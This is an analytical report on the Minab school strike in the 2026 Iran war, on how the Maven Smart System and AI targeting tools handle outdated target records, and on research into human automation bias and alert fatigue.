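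Palantir says that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Its point about the data is reasonable. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so it could not have fixed the DIA's entry.

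Palantir's denial leaves open whether staff misunderstood the product, and who led them to think it would warn them. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir changed the system so it could flag anomalies in the underlying intelligence. This suggests the earlier version did not do so reliably, which would support the claim that staff had expected too much of it.

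EconoTimes attributes a stronger claim to Bloomberg, that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both could be true. A recommendation might mean that the software picked the building out of thousands of old entries, or only that it ranked a target planners had already selected.

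The difference affects how much AI is to blame. If planners would have left the building off the first day's list without Maven's suggestion, the software helped cause the strike, even though its data came from elsewhere. If they would have attacked every listed building on the base anyway, the suggestion made little difference. The second possibility seems more likely, because the Guard's navy was a priority and the building had probably been on file for years. But nobody has published the record of Maven's recommendations, which could settle the question.

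The March and September accounts could both be true, since human analysts could have let the record go out of date and other staff could then have trusted software to catch the problem. CNN's report about ignored warnings is harder to reconcile with overreliance on Maven, because officers who had been told that the records were old did not need software to find that out. Perhaps the commanders who were warned and the staff who trusted Maven were different people, or perhaps confidence in Maven made the warnings seem less urgent, but the available reports don't settle the question.

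The best-supported explanation is therefore an outdated record that people failed to recheck. Overreliance on Maven is a plausible contributing cause, but the only public evidence for it is anonymous accounts of an unpublished review. Larry Lewis, the researcher on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing military tasks. His warning applies to Minab whatever Maven's role was.

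### The unpublished investigation

The military knew early on that it had probably hit the school. After a notable strike, it normally carries out a battle damage assessment, a three-stage review of what the weapons hit and what the attack achieved. Analysts completed the first two stages within a week, and their work indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

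According to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation by 11 March that would include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. An unnamed general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted the findings to the command in April. Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to the end". He said the school's location made the case more complex than the average strike. An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman dismissed his statements as "baseless fabrication".

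As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Sources told Cohen this was unprecedented for such a notable strike. They said leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment like the DIA's 2025 assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, which had contradicted Trump's claims of success. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and needed to be independent of the agencies involved in the strike.

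The official's argument has some merit, because the DIA would have been examining a mistake in its own data. But as one of CNN's sources pointed out, the investigation and the intelligence review could have run at the same time. Central Command also restricted the interview material to a handful of officers while US forces were still attacking Iran, so commanders who could have used it to avoid a similar mistake had no access to it.

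The official said the delay after April came from the need to look further into failures that went back years. In June, senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In July, 25 senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper to demand the findings, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office in *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026).

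Trump's accounts of the strike contradict one another, so none amounts to a formal admission. In March he said it "was done by Iran", then promised to accept the result of the inquiry. In June he said "Mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose, according to Crust News. He later told reporters "I don't think it was us" and said he had not read the Pentagon's report. In July he said old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been responsible, but doubted there could be a conclusive report.

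The Yeshiva World reported on 22 September that the US military had still not officially accepted responsibility for the attack on the school. The closest it has come is Cooper's testimony, cited in the same report, that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the Guard's base. By contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the Kabul drone strike of August 2021.

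A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been almost finished for months. The Democrats won control of Congress in those elections and have promised to investigate Hegseth's handling of the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026). On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

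## What does AI change in the making of targets?

US forces rely on the Maven Smart System more heavily now than when they attacked Minab. The platform grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A month later, the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

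AI targeting software shortens the work between noticing a possible target and attacking it. It can also help staff check whether a building on an old list has changed hands, but only if someone sets it up for that separate task.

### How Maven works

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir then built the platform that US forces use today. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the fullest public description of the platform. It was published by CSIS, a Washington think tank that had access to unpublished Palantir documents.

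Maven first gathers data. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. They probably also include the military's existing target database, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran*. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting information and 3 per cent analysing it.

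Because the sources use different formats, Maven converts their contents into standard "objects", each with properties and links to other objects. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* calls this the ontology layer. A satellite image, a radar track and a line from a database can all be attached to one object, such as a building on the map. Analysts still review the labels that the software assigns, so Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, goes too far when it concludes that they no longer interpret raw data. But an officer in a hurry can now work from the object without opening the evidence behind it.

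Computer vision, software that recognises things in images, supplies many of the labels. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, lists the tasks of computer vision as detecting, identifying and characterising objects in images and video. A possible target appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. Blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones, so a protected building missing from the no-strike list will have no blue box.

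Early versions of Project Maven's software worked badly. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project, described their first use in Somalia. The software assessed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using it. After more work, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen.

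A target then moves through the platform like a task on a project-management board. *Kill Chain* (2026), by the historian Kevin Baker, reconstructs the process from product demonstrations and training material. Three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The target then passes through a series of columns, one for each stage of the decision, and the software offers a ranked list of ways to attack it. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* identifies the tool that matches weapons to targets as the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Staff previously did all this in eight or nine separate systems, often copying detections from one to another by hand.

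People still approve the strikes, but they do less of the work beforehand. Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that computers were replacing people at three of the six points in the decision process where a person had been involved. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that the software could automate parts of the process to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects it to the weapon (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*).

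### What language models add

Palantir added Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024, years after the core system came into use. Accounts differ on what Claude did in the Iran war. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Baker says that language models do not detect targets, process radar or match weapons to targets.

The difference may depend on what "suggest" means. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. It could also process damage reports after an attack and produce a new list within minutes. A language model can do this with sites already on file, without detecting anything. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that such models can also look for patterns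 across thousands of computer-vision detections.

If a planner asks for every naval facility near a strait, for example, the answer will include any building there that the database still labels as one. A better language model will not catch outdated labels unless it also has newer evidence and is told to compare that evidence with the database. The Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 and recruited other suppliers, but changing the model would not correct the database entries.

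### How much faster is it?

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS, which calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The White House says US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

The tenfold figure should be treated with some caution. Long before Maven, US forces could attack on a huge scale if they had enough staff and months to prepare. Hamre cited 2,000 strikes a night for the 1991 Gulf War, though one target can take several strikes. Manson also told Hendrix that the first-day total in Iran "doesn't have to be because of AI". Many of those targets had probably been on file for years.

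The savings in staff are better documented. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University interviewed people involved in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises held by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), she reports that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Hvylya, which cites *The Economist*, Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps' work on Maven, said the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people. This is a smaller saving, but both claims could be true because planning a whole war involves much more than handling urgent targets.

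Army leaders also hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour. Probasco presents this as a goal that includes decisions to dismiss a target, whereas Sandboxx describes it as the number of targets Maven can nominate. The goal works out to one decision every 3.6 seconds or, as Baker calculates, 72 seconds per decision for each member of a 20-person team. That might be enough time to confirm that a vehicle on a live video feed is a tank, but it is hardly enough to look into the history of a building.

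None of these comparisons measures whether the targets were correct. Precise bombs can still miss the intended person when the intelligence is wrong, as happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, and according to Baker none of them killed the intended person.

Published accuracy figures for Maven are old. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and that the software's score could fall below 30 per cent in snow. Developers have since replaced or retrained those models, so the figures are a poor guide to the software of 2026. The newer public figures measure speed. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the geospatial agency, said that the delay between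 an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent (Defense One, 2025). He also said that one targeting cell had cut its work from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025).

Correctly recognising an object is also different from knowing whether it is a lawful target. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Shabibi (2026) recounts the case in *Maven's dawn* and finds no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still secret, so the study cannot show that the software increased the harm either.

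### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used AI to produce targets in Gaza at a similar pace. In November 2023 the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said that it once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new software produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

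In April 2024 the same news sites reported on Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The military had reportedly approved its use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name.

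Two of the errors they described involved information that had been correct earlier. Lavender sometimes marked a person using a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas member. In other cases, aircraft bombed a family home after the suspect had left, because nobody had checked again between the alert and the strike. A phone can change hands in an afternoon, so data about people can go out of date much faster than data about buildings.

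The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. It had been more open about the Gospel. It had promoted that system's role in producing targets quickly on its website, while stressing that people checked the recommendations. The military's description of Lavender is open to dispute, because a database that combines sources and ranks the results can do much of what the officers described.

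Later reporting supported parts of the officers' account. In December 2024 *The New York Times* found that Israel had used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days and then relied on AI to help find new ones. Its forces sometimes struck people several hours after last locating them. Human Rights Watch had concluded three months earlier that the military's digital tools appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Israeli military has not published the records that would show how often the Gospel or Lavender was wrong.

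The *Times* account points to a problem for any force that speeds up its strikes. Such a force will probably attack its best-checked targets first. As those run out, staff have to choose places they know less about, just when commanders have become used to a high number of strikes each day.

### An old record inside a fast system

An invented example shows how a platform like this can pass on an old mistake. Palantir and the Pentagon have not published how Maven handles dates or ranks targets, so the example describes a general risk, not how Maven actually works.

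In 2011, an analyst sees army lorries and a repair pit at a brick building in a port town and records it as a military vehicle workshop. The army leaves in 2017, and a clinic opens there a year later. By 2026 the platform holds this information:

| Information about the building | Source | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Function: military vehicle workshop | Satellite image | 2011 |
| Written description | Same image; another analyst revised the text in 2019 | 2011 |
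| Coordinates and aim point | New measurement | 2024 |
| Four large vehicles in the yard | Computer vision | Last week |

**The platform presents a judgement as a fact.** The original entry, "military vehicle workshop", was one analyst's judgement from one image. When the platform imports the entry, it displays the label as a property of the building, in the same way as its height or location. Every map, search and summary that draws on the building's record then repeats the label.

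**Screens and summaries can hide the age of evidence.** Each piece of information has its own date, but a crowded screen may show only one for the whole object. If it shows the most recent update, an officer will see last week's date even though the evidence for the building's function is 15 years old. A language model asked to summarise the file may also hide the age by writing that the site "repairs military vehicles", in the present tense, in a document with today's date.

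**Copies look like confirmation.** The platform might find the same label in four places: the national database, a regional command's target list, an ally's list and an old intelligence report. If each source wrongly listed a civilian building as military one time in ten, and the sources were independent, all four would be wrong together only once in 10,000 cases (0.1⁴). But if the other three copied the national database, the chance that all four are wrong is still one in ten. This happened before the Belgrade embassy bombing, when the supporting documents "created the illusion of multiple validations", as the political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by Baker, put it. Software that gathers 179 sources can create the same illusion in seconds, unless it records where each source got its information.

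The computer vision model correctly finds four large vehicles in the yard. They are ambulances and delivery vans, but the model may label them only as trucks, which an officer would expect to see at a workshop. The new detection, though correct, makes the old "workshop" label look more credible.

A planner asks for military sites that forces can attack on the first morning. The old workshop's file has an approved function, precise coordinates, an aim point and a weapon calculation, partly because staff have had 15 years to fill it in. A missile launcher that a drone found an hour ago has almost none of these, and it may move. Any ranking that rewards readiness will therefore tend to place the workshop above the launcher. The platform then recommends a weapon, and an officer has to decide whether to accept a complete file with no visible contradiction.

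**The strike appears to succeed.** If analysts see a collapsed roof and record the workshop as destroyed, the platform can remove it from the list and propose the next target. None of these steps reveals the clinic, although news reports might.

The US military has made this last kind of mistake before. During the Vietnam War it scattered about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and used computers to predict where supply convoys would be. The Air Force judged the system mainly by the system's own output, and claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign. According to Baker, the CIA found that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in North Vietnam.

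Most of these errors are older than AI, which mainly adds speed and scale. But AI also removes some of the chances for a person copying data between systems to notice an odd date. Copying by hand also introduced errors, so going back to it would not be a good remedy.

### Finding new objects and re-checking known places

The same tools could have found the clinic if they had been used to re-check known targets. Software finds new targets by searching an area for things that look like tanks, ships or launchers, but re-checking a known target means testing whether its existing label is still true.

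Much of the published military use is of the first kind. The Kentucky National Guard says one of its artillery brigades used Maven with the Broad Area Search – Targeting tool to scan the Middle East for enemy systems. Some contracts do cover known places. In June 2025 the geospatial agency hired the satellite company Maxar to monitor many specified locations at once, mainly to count aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars and to identify trends, according to Maxar (2025). Such counts could help show which old records need checking, even though they do not identify a building's function. If the number of army lorries at a workshop falls to zero and stays there for years, someone should review the workshop's record.

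A more direct method is change detection, in which software aligns two images of the same place, allows for differences in season, light and camera angle, and marks what has changed. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the geospatial agency, treats it as a separate function from object tracking and considers the technology mature.

The software has to compare this week's picture of the clinic with the one from 2011 that led the analyst to call the building a workshop. It might then mark a missing fence, a new car park and an ambulance bay. If it uses last month's picture instead, it will find nothing important, because the clinic has been there for eight years. At Minab, comparing the images from 2013 and 2016 would have shown the new walls and gates.

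Some changes won't show in images. If the clinic had kept the old fence and roof, the two pictures might look almost the same. In such cases, software can search other sources for contradictions. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. A language model could read the clinic's website in the local language, match its address to the coordinates and report that one source lists a military workshop while another lists a clinic. It should include the date and origin of each source so that a reviewer can check them.

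Public map listings can also be out of date, and an enemy could invent one to protect a real military site. The absence of a listing proves very little, particularly in a poor or rural area. A military that looks up its targets one by one on a commercial website could reveal what it plans to attack. It could avoid this by downloading the map data for a whole country and checking its targets against the data on its own computers.

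Any automatic check will raise false alarms. Suppose a command has 10,000 target records, of which 500 are out of date. The software flags 90 per cent of the outdated records, but also 10 per cent of the correct ones. (These rates are invented.) Staff would have to examine 1,400 records, of which 450 would be out of date. About two in three alarms would be false, but the staff would find nine-tenths of the errors by examining a seventh of the list. The other 50 outdated records would be among the 8,600 that raised no alarm.

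This looks like a very good use of AI. The sites are fixed, and the work can begin long before a war. A false alarm at that stage takes up some of an analyst's time, whereas a false detection during an attack can lead to deaths. The software only has to show a person which records to look at first, not decide whether a building is a lawful target.

Yet adoption has been slow. Pierson, whose account runs to January 2026, found that American analysts still largely scanned images and assessed changes by hand. She blames classification rules that keep developers from the data they need, a professional culture that values personal judgement, and a habit of treating commercial and public information as secondary. She reports that Israel, by contrast, used automated tools to alert analysts to changes at suspected facilities. She argues for wider use of AI, mainly out of concern that the United States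 will fall behind China, and her paper is not an independent test of the technology. A tool that reliably detects new construction may be much worse at detecting a change in who occupies a building.

Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the Minab strike, as The Yeshiva World reports.

Incentives may have held back the re-checking of targets as much as technology did. General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps and later led Central Command, judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting, according to Probasco. This gave them freedom to change their methods and helps explain why the system became so fast. But a re-check that removes a building from the target list adds work and leaves fewer targets to count, so it can look like a loss of efficiency unless commanders also count the errors staff find.

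## Can human reviewers keep up?

A rough calculation gives an idea of how many old records a team could check on the first day of a war. The numbers are illustrative, but they are similar in scale to the more than 1,000 targets US forces struck on the first day in Iran and the 20-person cell in the Army's exercises.

Suppose a staff has 1,000 target records that analysts last checked ten years ago, and each site has had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of becoming civilian. About 49 of the records are now wrong (1,000 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰) ≈ 49). Twenty reviewer posts staffed around the clock provide 480 hours of work a day, or about 29 minutes per record if all 1,000 are checked in one day. Filling those posts takes 60 people on eight-hour shifts.

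A full re-check might take four hours, because the reviewer has to find the original evidence, compare it with recent images, search public sources and ask another agency about anything odd. At that rate the team can re-check 120 records. If it picks them at random, about six will be wrong. A team that catches 90 per cent of errors will correct about five of those, leaving about 44 wrong records on the list.

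| Change to the example | Wrong records before review | Wrong records after review |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49 | 44 |
| Last check 20 years ago | 95 | 85 |
| Last check one year ago | 5 | 4 |
| 40 reviewer posts | 49 | 38 |
| Riskier building types first | 49 | 36 |
| Software-flagged records first | 49 | 15 |
| Enough staff for all 1,000 records | 49 | 5 |

The row on building types assumes that half of the outdated records are among those for 200 ordinary town buildings, and that the team checks those first. The row on software assumes a tool that flags 90 per cent of outdated records and 10 per cent of correct ones. It would flag 139 records, 44 of them outdated, and the team would check 120 of the 139.

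The age of the records makes the biggest difference. If analysts had checked every record a year ago, the list would contain only about five errors before the review began. But once the war has started, nobody can change how old the records are, and the order of review matters more than the number of reviewers. Doubling the team removes about five more errors, while starting with the flagged records removes about 29 more.

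The original 20 posts could re-check the targets for 1,000 strikes in just over eight days, and most fixed sites are on file long before that work would have to start. An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft claims that people are incapable of verifying enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. That is true of a small team that starts on the morning of the attack, since re-checking the whole list in one day would take 167 posts. Re-checking 1,000 records once a year takes 4,000 hours, or two to three full-time analysts.

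The team could also spend 29 minutes on every record. This would find more errors than four-hour checks on 120 random records if the shorter check caught more than 11 per cent of the errors, which comparing old and new images might well do. All of these results depend on reviewers noticing errors in the records they check, which may be harder if software has already suggested an answer.

### Do people accept wrong advice from AI?

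*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two mistakes that automation bias can cause. People may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having good reason to follow it.

Accidents have been linked both to trusting automated systems too much and to trusting them too little. Two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in 2003, and Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, put part of the blame on a habit of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the computer system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

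Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in the technology switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. These figures measure how readily people defer to AI rather than how often it misleads them, because they include switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

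In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the analysis included only cases in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. Both groups much more often made the opposite mistake of keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right, which happened in about 45 per cent of all disagreements.

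Training may explain why the cadets did better, though they also took the test three years after the public did, when AI had become more familiar. Checking an old target record is harder than the cadets' task. They had a guide to aircraft shapes in front of them and could see that the advice was wrong, whereas a reviewer with an outdated record sees genuine evidence that supports the wrong answer.

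The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent for one still in testing). This makes sense if the tests covered the task at hand. But staff who have good reason to trust a platform's detection of vehicles may also trust the building labels it imported from an old database.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system. They found algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and no evidence of automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that this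 gap disappeared when they received more detail. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether the study's participants behaved differently because researchers were watching, given reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's suggestions in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty decisions were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. They also point out that standing procedures can instruct staff to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants, and an experiment on individuals would not detect that.

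The Israeli result is only mildly reassuring about outdated records, because they often come from human analysts, a source participants trusted more.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), Australian officer cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some films carried correct or incorrect labels like those from computer vision, and others carried none. The labels had no significant effect on the 54 cadets who saw clear films or on another 27 who saw blurred ones, but samples this small could miss a moderate effect. The cadets could also judge the scene for themselves, whereas a reviewer can't tell from a satellite image of a roof whether sailors or pupils are underneath.

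Other researchers have found much more deference. In simulated life-or-death decisions, about two-thirds of participants changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's *Study* (2024). The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. There is less evidence on more senior officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI, but did not measure their mistakes.

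Medicine is the best comparison for advice from language models, since doctors also have to reach judgements from incomplete files. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted 27.4 per cent of one model's incorrect outputs and distrusted 52.9 per cent of its correct ones. They made fewer such errors with a model that used tools and let them verify its steps. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) indicates in its title that the same advice can make doctors more accurate overall and still mislead them in some cases.

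When the AI is usually right, reviewers' mistakes can look rare if they are counted as a share of all cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist's accuracy suffered from adopting the AI's error. That is 0.2 per cent of all readings but a tenth of the AI's errors. Outdated records are also a small minority, so to know how well its reviewers handle them, a military would need to measure reviewers' mistakes as a share of outdated records, not of all records.

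Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that AI recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another experiment with pathologists, found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect an increase. It did seem to make the errors more severe.

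Even so, a small team in a hurry may miss fewer errors by accepting wrong advice than by leaving records unopened. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example also accepted wrong advice at the cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3 per cent, so that they caught about 83 per cent of errors instead of 90. They would miss less than one extra error among 120 records chosen at random, while the 880 unopened records would contain about 43 errors.

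### When the software raises no flag

A reviewer can also take the lack of a warning as a sign that a record is sound, as some Central Command staff may have done with Maven.

How reasonable this is depends on whether the tool examined the record. In the worked example, the tool leaves 861 records unflagged, of which about five are outdated. The chance that an unflagged record is outdated is thus 0.6 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent before the check, so the lack of a flag is fairly good evidence that the record is current. But if the tool never examined the record, perhaps because it had no recent image of the site, the chance is still 4.9 per cent. A reviewer cannot tell these two cases apart on a screen that displays only warnings.

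The recent military experiments did not test for this mistake. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not, because participants could never correct an answer without first receiving advice.

Research in other fields gives reason for concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies of aviation and monitoring tasks in which people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Students with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than students who watched the instruments without one, partly because they missed events the aid had not flagged.

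Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained over-reliance on automation as a problem of how people divide their attention. People with several tasks tend to neglect the one a machine seems to be handling. Better software can add to the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

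The flight task is closer to record review than aircraft recognition is, because people have to look for a problem nobody has pointed out. But the students only had to glance at another instrument, whereas a reviewer may have to find an old image, request a new one and send a change request to the organisation that controls the entry. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort. This suggests a cumbersome correction process could leave errors in a database even after someone has had the chance to fix them.

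### Do repeated warnings help?

More warnings might not solve the problem, because people learn to ignore them. Most of the evidence for this "alert fatigue" comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations.

A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were sensible, because the alert did not matter for that patient. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats.

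Reviewers could easily come to ignore warnings about old intelligence too. If a system marked all 1,000 records in the worked example as out of date because of their age, 951 of the warnings would concern sites that had not changed. An officer who ignored every warning would be right 95 per cent of the time, and might never learn about the other 49 sites. Warnings based on signs of change would be far fewer, and each would give the reviewer a specific reason to look at the site.

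Doctors can usually ask the patient when an alert looks doubtful. A targeting officer has no such option, so a warning may be harder to resolve and more tempting to dismiss. Senior officers reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike, and CNN's sources said they wanted to avoid delay, so fatigue may have had little to do with it.

Reducing the number of alarms is also risky. In August 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and more than 200 people died. Air traffic control had a system that could have warned that the aircraft was too low, but the US aviation regulator had restricted it to get rid of nuisance alarms. US accident investigators listed the restriction as a contributing factor. A military command that sets its software to flag fewer old records could create the same danger, particularly if the staff using it don't know about the change.

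### Where does the saved time go?

Supporters of AI in targeting reasonably respond that analysts can spend more of their time on judgement if software gathers the data.

Under the old division of work that Drew Cukor described, an analyst who spent ten hours on a target would spend 582 minutes gathering information and 18 analysing it. If software halved the gathering time, it would free 291 minutes. The analyst could spend all of them analysing the same target, which would raise the analysis time to more than five hours. Or the command could demand nearly twice as many targets, each still with 18 minutes of analysis.

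Faster work can also keep information fresh. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired US Air Force general David Deptula says planners told him that in 2015, approval for a strike on Islamic State in Syria could take more than 45 days. If analysts check a building at the start of such a process and nobody looks again, their information is over six weeks old by the time of the attack. The same article describes a Palantir demonstration of software that combines several sources to help identify whether civilians are in or next to a proposed target. Checking for civilians would be a valuable use of the saved time, but a demonstration at a trade event does not show how often staff do it in a war.

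CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but does not measure either. Comparing the Army's 20-person cell with its much larger 2003 predecessor suggests that the Army used much of the efficiency gain to reduce staff, but does not show how long the 20 people spent weighing each target.

Shereshevsky expects AI to lead to more attacks. The law of war permits forces to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. In the past, forces left many such targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that AI weakens this restraint by supplying far more targets. Shereshevsky presents this argument as theory and leaves open whether armies fighting bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without AI.

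*AI Consilium* summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer. AI may therefore improve decisions without making them faster, if people have time to use it well. A targeting cell with a daily quota may not have that time unless its commander accepts fewer targets. The Pentagon could compare how long officers spend on each file with and without Maven, but it has not published such figures.

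## Does faster targeting change what counts as feasible?

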